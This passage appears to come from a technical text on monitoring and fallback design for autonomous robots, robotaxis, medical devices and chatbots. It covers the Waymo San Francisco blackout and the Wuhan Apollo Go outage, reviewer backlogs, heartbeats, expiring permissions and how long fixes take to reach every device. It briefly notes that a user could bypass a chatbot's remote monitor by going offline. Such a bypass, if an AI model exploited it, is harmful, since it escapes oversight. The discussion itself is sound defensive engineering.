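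Sinha and colleagues prove that a robot with at least one recovery route at the start will always keep at least one, and will reach, within a fixed time, the place the language model chooses. The proof assumes that the planner predicts the robot's motion correctly and that the language model's answer arrives within K steps. It does not cover whether the language model chooses well.

In 500 simulated scenarios, a delivery drone using AESOP always reached the recovery area that the language model had chosen. The drone reached it in 23% of scenarios with a planner that kept recovery routes but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that started planning a recovery only after the danger was known.

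The simulation allowed 1.5 s for an answer, but cloud models took longer when Sinha and colleagues measured them from the drone's onboard computer. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 s on average to reason through a case, and GPT-4 took 18.9 s. The simulated drone, which flew at an average of 2.5 m/s, would cover less than 4 m in 1.5 s but 47 m in 18.9 s.

In a test with written scenarios for an air taxi, the slower model, GPT-4, was much better than GPT-3.5 at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it missed about a third of the dangers. These models are old and their timings are out of date, but a designer still has to choose between a quick verdict and a more carefully reasoned one.

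The team also tested a real drone that was trying to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, the test drone diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. These flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but a few demonstrations can't establish a failure rate.

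In simulated driving, a version of the detector that worked directly from camera images caught 86% of dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. When its stored experience came only from other routes, it wrongly flagged 57% of normal scenes, because it treated small visual differences as anomalies. A fleet using such a detector could overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms when it enters a new city. A detector that compared written descriptions of the scene did not have this problem.

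Engineers can also train a device to choose when to use the cloud. *UniLCD* (Sengupta, Shangguan and colleagues, 2024) does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards its choices earn. A routing module on a simulated robot learns when to use a small local model and when to use a larger one in the cloud, with rewards that reflect safety, energy use and delay. In a crowded navigation task, UniLCD improved overall performance and efficiency by more than 35% over earlier ways of splitting the work. Energy savings can raise a combined figure like this, so it is weak evidence of greater safety. A robot that learns alone may also fail to allow for other robots using the same cloud service.

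### When requests exceed the reviewers' capacity

A review service keeps up only while this condition holds:

devices × requests per device per hour ≤ reviewers × cases each reviewer clears per hour

A hypothetical fleet has 800 vehicles and 20 reviewers, each of whom can clear 120 cases an hour. On a normal day each vehicle averages one request an hour, so the reviewers receive about 800 requests an hour and could handle 2,400. If the requests are independent, chance will rarely move the hourly total by more than about 60. Judging by its records, the operator would appear to employ three times as many reviewers as it needs.

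Then a power cut raises the rate to six requests per vehicle. Reviewers receive 4,800 requests an hour but clear only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour. A request sent one hour into the surge waits an hour while reviewers clear the cases ahead of it.

This describes devices that keep working and sending new requests while the old ones wait. A car that stops until it gets an answer can't send another request, so the backlog in this fleet can never exceed 800, but stopped cars accumulate on the street. Each car drives for ten minutes on average between requests, and the reviewers answer 40 requests a minute. The fleet settles at 400 cars driving and 400 blocking traffic while they wait an average of ten minutes for an answer, even though every reviewer is working at full capacity. The stopped cars may also trap others, which then need help too.

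### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it. The car normally then proceeds.

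The times in the table come from three sources. Smart Cities Dive reports the outage's start time, citing the power company PG&E. Waymo (2026) described its own operations in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The delays to emergency crews come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

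| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
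| 5:32 pm | Crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them; at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold to Waymo |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day |

Most junctions caused no trouble. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the filing. California counts such a stop when the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

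Staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its roadside teams or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that emergency workers moved two more cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals. Both accounts also mistake a count of more than 1,500 stops for the number of robotaxis that stalled.

The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line was meant to help emergency crews get stalled cars moved, but it failed when the most cars were stalled. According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March, Waymo blamed the same surge of requests for delays on both services.

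The city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA says these figures are far too low because its staff were busy keeping services running.

### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they worked during smaller outages. This time the requests arrived together, answers came late, and some cars stayed at junctions until someone replied.

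The public figures don't fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 dark signals had produced one request, and each of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo has since reported having on duty could clear a request every 30 seconds, they would have cleared the whole day's requests in 50 minutes. Either the requests took much longer than 30 seconds each, fewer assistants were available, there were more than 7,000 requests, or many requests arrived close together.

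Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offers another possible explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He says that companies in this industry often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He wrote most of the post before Waymo published its account and presents the idea as speculation.

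The backlog also can't explain every blocked crew. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge Waymo describes.

Waymo could settle some of these questions by publishing the number of requests and the waiting times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January conference with the regulator, the company declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It released the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

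Smith's more basic objection is that a car waiting in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not stop, has not reached a safe state. He says such a system arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which requires the car to reach a safe condition by itself. The design assumed that waiting would do little harm. That is reasonable for one car at a quiet junction, but S and R both rise sharply when the car is blocking an ambulance.

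Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the episode to a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified, because the rule requiring cars to request confirmation was part of the system's design, and Waymo has since changed it with a software update.

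Koopman also thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Both say in a Cyprus Mail article that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

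San Francisco's agencies have similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, exercises to test those plans, and data on where cars stop and for how long. They also point to a warning before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text from the mayor.

By November 2026 Mayor Daniel Lurie, once a supporter of Waymo, had warned the state that emergency crews could be blocked by many stalled cars. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, quotes his demand to companies: "Prove it before you deploy it." Hatlestad is a climate campaigner who opposes expanding robotaxi service, but the city's records from the blackout support the mayor's concern.

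### Letting the cars decide more

The most direct way to prevent a backlog is to send fewer requests. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars that receive this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic signals. In the invented fleet, the cars would have to resolve at least half of the requests in the surge themselves for the reviewers to keep up.

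A central service can tell a single failed traffic light from a widespread power cut more easily than a car at the light can. It can then raise the lower threshold for this situation only.

Letting cars skip confirmation is risky because confirmation sometimes prevents a mistake. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could drive against an officer's signal. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control. He does not link the recall to the blackout update, but the recall shows that the cars could still misread the kind of junction that a blackout creates. A car allowed to cross dark junctions alone should still escalate when it detects a person directing traffic.

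Local authority also needs a simple rule that is nearly always safe, such as treating a dark signal as a four-way stop. Floodwater has no equivalent rule, because a camera can't easily measure its depth. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads. On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and this time several cars stopped and blocked junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Changing the threshold for stopping would only trade one of these failures for the other. The cars need either a better way to measure the water or a way to stay away from it.

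### Answering the most urgent requests first

A priority queue can reduce the harm that waiting causes, although it does not clear cases faster. If a tenth of the waiting cars are blocking ambulances or buses, reviewers can answer those almost at once while the rest wait slightly longer. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created such a triage system, but gave no details.

The system first has to identify which cases are urgent. A stopped car may detect a siren behind it, but it can't detect that an ambulance three streets away is about to turn into its road. The city has that information and already sends robotaxi companies messages to avoid the area around an emergency. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want these messages to feed directly into Waymo's software. According to KQED, the company's representative could not commit to this at the hearing.

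The order also matters when robotaxis block one another, as Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout. Suppose three are in a row and the one at the back sent its request first. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival will first clear a car that can't move. Starting with the car at the front would be better, but the software can do this only if it treats the row as one problem instead of three separate requests.

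Emergency workers need a separate line with its own staff, so that a surge of requests from cars can't tie up the people who answer the phone. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds, but a quick answer helps only if that operator can get the car moved. At the hearing, Waymo said it now always keeps a line open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

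### Reserve staff and early withdrawal

The invented fleet would need 40 reviewers to keep up with its surge, twice its normal number. Paying 20 extra people to wait for a blackout is expensive, so an operator might keep them on call. If the extra reviewers took half an hour to log in, about 380 cars would be waiting by then. With all 40 at work, cutting the queue to 50 cars would take roughly another 20 minutes.

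On-call staff therefore need an early warning. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, but an alert based on the dark signals themselves could come sooner. On 20 December, almost four hours passed between the start of the outage and the surge in requests, and Waymo's cars were detecting dark signals throughout that time. A central service that counted the dark signals could have called in staff, or changed the cars' instructions, by mid-afternoon.

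Waymo says it has also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it gave the hearing no numbers. A reserve that suits today's fleet will be too small for one twice the size, which is a good argument for tying permits to fleet size, as Koopman and Cummings suggest. Some supervisors were alarmed that assistants work as far away as the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. Distance can also help, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect an office in Manila.

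An operator can also take its cars off the road before they need help. After suspending its service in the blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and then returned them to its depots in waves. But the city's reports peaked in the next two hours, probably in part because many cars were already stuck and the others still had to cross junctions with no working traffic lights to reach the depots.

Withdrawing cars from service works much better with notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am on a Monday, a few days after the November floods, because forecasters expected more storms. Passengers lost their rides, but the company could get its cars off the streets before the water rose. An earthquake would give no notice and might also cut the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to reach even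 a fully staffed review centre.

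## What the system should do when the connection drops

Designers have to decide beforehand what a car will do when it loses its connection. It can continue as before, stop, or continue within narrower limits, such as a lower speed or a shorter list of permitted tasks. The best choice depends mainly on how dangerous it is to stop.

### A motorway car, an insulin pump and a chatbot

On a motorway, stopping in the lane is usually the worst policy. Suppose traffic is moving at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) and a lorry changes lane, revealing a stopped car 60 m ahead of the next driver. If that driver takes 1.5 s to react, their car travels 47 m before the brakes take hold. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 13 m slows it only to about 63 mph before it hits the stopped car.

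A car can continue as before for the few seconds it spends in a short tunnel. But the longer the link is down, the more likely the car is to meet something it can't resolve alone. After half a minute or so, it should accept no new passengers, avoid roadworks and head for the next exit or a hard shoulder, where it can stop.

This only works if the car can drive there without help. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal for United Nations guidance in which remote staff support "tactical functions" while the car keeps performing the entire driving task. A car built this way loses that support when the link fails but can still drive itself. A car that a person drives remotely needs a simpler onboard system that can at least get it to the shoulder.

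An automated insulin pump has two links that can fail. A short-range radio link brings readings from a glucose sensor on the patient's skin, and an internet link sends data to the cloud. If only the internet link fails, a pump that calculates doses on board can continue as before.

Losing the connection to the glucose sensor is more serious. If the last reading was high, an insulin pump that continued as before might keep giving extra insulin while the patient's blood sugar fell. Stopping insulin is also dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. Many automated pumps therefore return to a preset rate, stop making automatic corrections and alert the patient.

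A chatbot on a phone can usually hold its answers until the connection returns. The delay can still do harm, for example to someone in the mountains who needs first-aid advice. A reasonable compromise is to let a local guard model approve ordinary text while anything irreversible, such as a payment, waits for the remote monitor.

The chatbot should never be able to do more offline than online. Otherwise a user could get round the monitor by switching on flight mode.

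### Detecting a lost connection

A broken link produces only silence, and so does a working link when nobody has anything to send. Engineers distinguish the two with a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is working. A delivery robot might use one as follows:

1. Every second, the robot sends a numbered message and the cloud service returns the same number. The number stops a delayed reply to an old message from counting as a new one.
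2. Each correct reply restarts a timer on the robot.
3. If the robot misses three replies in a row, it treats the link as lost and applies its offline policy. The cloud service runs its own timer and lists the robot as missing.
4. When replies return, the robot waits for ten in a row before it resumes normal operation. This prevents a weak signal from switching it back and forth.

Waiting for more missed replies before declaring the link lost reduces false alarms but slows the robot's response. If 1% of exchanges fail at random, a robot that reacted to a single missed reply would declare the link lost every 100 seconds on average. Three misses in a row would occur by chance about once every 12 days. Real losses tend to come in clusters, so an operator would have to choose the number of misses from records of its own network.

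A heartbeat also shows only that the part sending it is working. If the service's network software answers automatically, the heartbeats will continue after the monitor behind it has crashed. It is better for the monitor itself to reply, ideally after judging a small test case correctly. Even this check would not have revealed the problem in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars were waiting for answers from people.

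### Permission that runs out

An offline robot can't receive an order to stop. If an operator discovers a brake fault and withdraws its robots from service, the connected robots stop at once, but an offline one keeps running unless it already has an instruction that covers the situation.

A time-limited permission is an instruction of this kind. Computer scientists call it a lease, and it could work like this:

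1. The service sends the robot permission to operate for 10 minutes, with a stated software version and stated operating limits. A digital signature lets the robot check that the message is genuine.
2. The robot counts the 10 minutes from the moment it requested the permission, so a slow reply can't extend the time. It uses a counter that only runs forwards, because somebody could set an ordinary clock back. If the robot restarts and loses the count, it treats the permission as expired.
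3. While the link works, the robot keeps renewing the permission and so always has nearly 10 minutes left.
4. To withdraw the permission, the service orders the robot to stop and refuses to renew. An offline robot misses the order, but its permission soon runs out.
5. When the permission expires, the robot enters its fallback state. If it needs time to reach a safe place, it has to set off before then.

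The difficult choice is how long the permission should last. Suppose each robot loses its connection once a day, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than T minutes is then e^(−T/10).

If a robot's permission to keep running lasts T minutes, the robot stops needlessly whenever an outage lasts longer than that. For T = 10, the chance that an outage does so is e^(−1), or 37%, so the robot stops needlessly about every 2.7 days. For T = 60, the chance is e^(−6), or 0.25%, which is about one needless stop every 400 days. The table includes figures for a fleet of 4,000 robots.

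| Length of permission | Needless stops for one robot | Needless stops across the fleet | Longest a disconnected robot can run after a revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Every 1.6 days | About 2,400 a day | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Every 2.7 days | About 1,500 a day | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Every 20 days | About 200 a day | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Every 400 days | About 10 a day | 60 minutes |

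Each extra 23 minutes of permission cuts the needless stops to a tenth, but it also lets a robot run longer with a known fault, as the last column shows. A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel 7.2 km with a known brake fault before a 60-minute permission ran out.

Someone who deliberately blocks the signal can keep a robot running for the whole hour, but few robots would run that long by accident. At any moment, about 28 of the 4,000 are offline, and most outages end long before an hour is up, which lets the revocation through. A robot that is offline when the operator revokes its permission runs for another 2.6 minutes on average if permissions last 10 minutes, and 9.8 minutes if they last 60.

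Very long outages are probably more common in practice than in this distribution, because a damaged mast can take hours to repair. If one outage in 100 lasted several hours, each robot with a 60-minute permission would stop about every 80 days instead of every 400.

The calculation also treats each robot's outages as independent, but expiring permissions, which are meant to contain faults, can create a common-cause failure. If the service that renews them fails, every connected robot stops receiving renewals at once. With 10-minute permissions, an 11-minute fault in the data centre would let them all expire and stop the entire fleet.

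Using two stages reduces this risk. After 10 minutes without renewal, the robots could slow down and finish their current deliveries, and they would have to stop only after 60 minutes. The operator can also run the renewal service on separate computers in two places, but should still plan for all the robots stopping at once, including where thousands of them would wait.

### The Wuhan outage

More than 100 robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, and the cause is still not public. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Police began to receive calls at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars with flashing hazard lights on major roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered round them.

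The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors did open. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service in well under a minute and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

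Other passengers had less success with the button. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* describes a passenger named Lu who couldn't reach anyone with it while he sat in his car on an elevated road, with lorries passing on both sides. At about 10 pm, after nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. He was able to leave at about 11 pm, when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. If his times are right, his car stopped almost an hour before the first calls that police mention.

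Early the next morning, police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure" as the cause and said that everyone had got out safely and nobody was hurt. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper.

The more specific explanations remain unconfirmed. Customer-service staff blamed the network when they spoke to passengers. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an August report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, refers to a fault in the cloud system but does not say who established this. An earlier column on the same site, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says without naming a source that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered an automatic stop. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars,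 but they were guessing.

The passengers' accounts fit several of these explanations. Lu's car could still move two hours later, so its motor and steering presumably worked. Another passenger's car drove for more than ten minutes while warning of a problem, then stopped. A car programmed to stop after some time without a connection might do this, but so might a car with a faulty self-check, or one waiting for a cloud service that had crashed while the network still worked.

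The number of cars that stopped also doesn't show whether the fault hit every active car or only some of them. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at about 400, which would mean that roughly a quarter stopped, but we don't know how many of the others were on the road that evening.

Stopping in a lane of an elevated ring road is a poor fallback, whatever the cause. If the cars did stop because they had lost their connection, they followed a policy that suits a delivery robot on a pavement. The help system also failed some passengers. One quoted by 凤凰网 pressed the emergency button repeatedly and called the official number more than 20 times before anyone answered. If the button relies on the same servers as the car, one fault can disable both, so the button should have a separate connection to a person.

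### Permits after Wuhan

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. At the end of April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars after three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilots or enter more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. Two competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

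Some cities gradually began issuing the permits again in July, after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to a second Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go's own service reportedly returned to Wuhan in August, and by the 3rd passengers could book cars in three districts. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart in the suburbs, away from the busiest roads, and in one district users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation. In early September, Baidu still had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, so other operators could not check whether their cars had the same weakness.

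New rules may make a repeat less likely. *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026) reports that China's first mandatory safety standard for cars at automation levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The July column on 凤凰网 says that the draft sent for approval required a car to rely on its own systems when its connection was unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, but does not say whether that text kept the requirement.

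Since 30 October 2026, operators in Shanghai have had to send staff to an immobilised driverless test car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's author compiled it with the help of language models and describes it as not authoritative. The rule is useful for one car but would be hard to follow if 100 stopped at once. If ten crews each needed half an hour per car, the last car would be in the way for five hours.

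### When only the remote alert fails

A glucose monitor handled a failure of its cloud service much better because its most important alarm did not depend on the cloud. Dexcom's sensor normally sends a reading every five minutes to the wearer's phone or a handheld receiver, which sounds an alarm if blood sugar is too low. An app called Follow sends the readings to relatives through Dexcom's servers.

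At the end of November 2019, Follow stopped working for many users, and the company took days to restore it fully. The sensors kept measuring and the wearers' own devices could still sound their alarms, so the outage was mostly an inconvenience for adults who wake up when the alarm sounds.

A local alarm may not be enough for a small child. A four-year-old who sleeps through it depends on a parent, who may be in another room or at work. The parent has to notice the alert and bring sugar before the response deadline, so the remote link is part of this family's safety system, even if the manufacturer sees it as an extra.

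The outage was also hard to notice, because a parent hears nothing whether the child is healthy or the server has failed. A timer on the parent's phone would help if it sounded after, say, 20 minutes without a reading. It has to run on the phone because a failed server can't send a warning. With the daily outages assumed above, the timer would sound needlessly about once a week, often at night, and some parents would turn it off.

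Local alarms can fail too. In 2025, Dexcom recalled some receivers because a speaker fault could silence their alerts. A working remote alert would be the backup in that case, which is a good reason to keep both local and remote alerts.

### Storing records until the link returns

While a device is offline, it has to store its monitoring records and send them later, a method called store and forward. A camera that produces 3 MB of video a second fills 10 GB of storage in 56 minutes. The same space would hold 111 incident clips of 30 seconds, or more than seven years of one-line verdicts from a robot that works 10 hours a day.

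When storage fills up during an outage, the device should delete routine video first and then thin out the random samples. Overwriting the oldest records first is simpler, but it may delete those from the start of the outage, which often show the cause. The device should keep clips of collisions and interventions for as long as it can, and it has room to keep every verdict, permission change and software version. It also needs a limit on each type of clip. Otherwise, hundreds of false alarms from a dirty camera could push out the only recording of a crash.

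The device should also record what it deleted. Suppose it normally keeps a random 1% of unflagged images, so that each stands for 100. If it deletes half of those saved images at random to free up space, each remaining image stands for 200. An engineer who doesn't know about the deletion would still count each one as 100, and so would estimate half as many missed errors as they should.

Clocks also drift apart when devices are offline. A typical quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts in a million, which is 1.7 s a day or about 12 s a week. If one robot brakes and another hits it from behind a second later, this drift could make the records show the collision first.

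When the link returns, the service can compare the robot's clock with its own and correct the stored times. If the clock is 12 s fast after a week, an event from the middle of the week probably happened about 6 s before its recorded time. This assumes that the clock drifted steadily, which may be wrong if the robot spent three days in a cold van, so the corrected time should include a margin of error. Numbering the records in sequence preserves the order of each robot's events, even if its clock resets.

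Late records can overturn a judgement that was reasonable at the time. Suppose a gateway raises an alert when three robots report suspicious images within 60 seconds. Robots A and B report, but C is offline, so the gateway raises no alert. Forty minutes later C reconnects, and its record shows that it rejected a suspicious image within the same 60 seconds. The gateway should group records by when the events happened, not when the records arrived, and raise the alert even though it is late.

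By then, staff may have acted on the earlier result, for example by sending A and B back to the same aisle. The gateway should therefore keep the original result, add the corrected one and notify whoever acted on the original. Overwriting it would make the staff look careless in a later investigation, even though they had no way to know about C. Until C reconnects, the gateway should report the result as "inconclusive".

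Missing devices also distort fleet statistics, because they are not a random sample. A crash can destroy a robot's radio, and a flood can damage both the robots and the phone masts. If a central service counts only the robots that report, its safety figures may look best on the day with the worst accidents. The operator should give each daily figure alongside the number of devices that have yet to report, and revise the figure as their records arrive.

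A shared outage also ends for every robot at once. If 4,000 robots immediately upload their video, they may overload the newly recovered link. Each robot should send its short event records first, then upload its video at a random time within the next few hours.

### Choosing a location

A remote monitor is enough only if the response deadline is longer than the longest outage the designers plan for plus the time needed to respond once the link returns. The average outage is a poor guide to how long outages can last. A device that loses its connection once a day, for 10 minutes on average, will still be offline for over an hour about once a year.

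If the deadline is too short for this, a local system has to take over. A timer and a brake may be enough if the device can stop safely. If stopping is dangerous, the device needs the sensors, computing power and stored instructions to keep working without help, which makes it much more expensive to build. The table applies this reasoning to typical cases, with approximate deadlines and outage lengths.

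| Response deadline | Outages to plan for | Is stopping dangerous? | Where the monitor should run | What to do when the link drops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Any length | Rarely | Device | Continue under onboard checks, then stop when the permission expires | Delivery robot on a pavement |
| Under a second | Any length | Yes | Device, with the ability to reach a safe place alone | Narrow the operating limits, then stop in a safe place | Car on a motorway |
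| Ten minutes | Seconds | No | Gateway or cloud | Continue briefly, then stop | Overheating conveyor motor in a city warehouse |
| Ten minutes | Hours | No | Device or local gateway | Continue under the local monitor; stop if that fails too | The same motor at a remote mine |
| Minutes to hours | Hours | Yes | Device for dose limits and alarms; cloud for alerts to relatives | Return to a preset rate if the sensor is lost; otherwise continue | Insulin pump |
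| Before the answer appears | Any length | Rarely | Any location | Hold the answer, or let a local guard approve low-risk text | Chatbot on a phone |
| Weeks | Hours or days | Either | Cloud, with limits on the device | Continue and store the records | Worn gripper on a robot arm |

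## How long a safety fix takes to reach every device

A central service can detect within days that every device in a fleet shares a fault, but each local model keeps the fault until its device receives a fix. A device's exposure window runs from the discovery of the fault until the device receives either the fix or a restriction that keeps it away from the danger. A cloud model avoids most of this delay because the operator can replace it and send every later request to the new version.

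### From discovery to confirmation

Suppose a fleet's delivery robots keep catching their wheels in tram tracks after rain. A fix goes through eight steps:

1. Discovery: the operator notices that the incidents in different cities have something in common.
2. Diagnosis: engineers replay the recordings and find that the model mistakes wet rails for painted lines.
3. Interim restriction: the operator forbids the robots to cross tram tracks in the rain.
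4. Retraining: engineers collect and label images of wet rails and train a new version of the model.
5. Testing: they check that the new version recognises wet rails and has not become worse at anything else.
6. Delivery: each robot downloads the new version when it next has a good connection.
7. Installation: the robot verifies the file, waits until it is parked, and restarts with the new model.
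8. Confirmation: the operator checks that every robot runs the new version and that wheels no longer get caught.

The operator can restrict the robots before diagnosing the fault, because the operator only needs to know when the robots fail. A restriction sent as a 2 kB rule also downloads in a fraction of a second on a weak link of one megabit a second, while a 2 GB model takes almost four and a half hours.

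But the robot's software must already be able to apply the rule. For this rule, it needs a map that shows the tram tracks and a way to tell when it is raining. If the designers did not include a way to limit routes by weather, the operator would have to withdraw the robots from whole districts or write new software before applying the rule.

### Counting the exposure

A fleet of 10,000 devices might have 90% that connect daily, 9% weekly and 1% monthly. If a fix becomes available at a random point between two connections, a device waits on average half the interval between them.

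| Devices | How often they connect | Average wait | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Daily | 0.5 days | 4,500 device-days |
| 900 | Weekly | 3.5 days | 3,150 device-days |
| 100 | Monthly | 15 days | 1,500 device-days |
| 10,000 | | 0.9 days | 9,150 device-days |

The least-connected tenth of devices accounts for 4,650 device-days, or about half of the total. After a week, more than 99% of the fleet would have the fix, but about 77 devices would still have the fault, some for another three weeks.

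Irregular connections make the wait longer. A device whose gaps alternate between 1 and 13 days connects once a week on average, but a fix is 13 times as likely to come out during a long gap as during a short one. The average wait is therefore about six days, compared with three and a half for a device that connects every seven days.

These figures cover only delivery. If diagnosis, retraining and testing take 30 days, all 10,000 devices keep the fault during that time, which adds 300,000 device-days. Instant delivery would then reduce the total by only 3%. A restriction sent one day after discovery, if it completely prevented the harm, would reduce the total by 94%, to about 19,000 device-days.

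Device-days are a crude measure because a robot in storage counts as much as one that works all day. Hours of use would be better, especially if devices that rarely connect are also the busiest, as they might be at a remote mine.

### Two Waymo recalls

In two recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a full fix. A US recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and the cars don't have to go back to a garage if new software is enough. Waymo reported both defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filings. The dates below come from those filings, except those for the flood software and the return to service in San Antonio, which come from local news outlets.

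| Step | Flooded roads (3,791 vehicles) | Freeway construction zones (3,871 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 April | 11 and 19 April in Phoenix; 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Interim restriction | 20 April | After the Phoenix incidents, and again after a meeting on 19 May |
| Decision to recall | 24 April | 8 June |
| Full software fix | By October, according to Waymo | 16 to 29 June |
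| Return to service | September in San Antonio | From 25 June on freeways |

### Flooded roads

The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to The Next Web.

Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and new maps to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. All the affected cars had the restriction that day, but they still lacked software to make them stop at the water.

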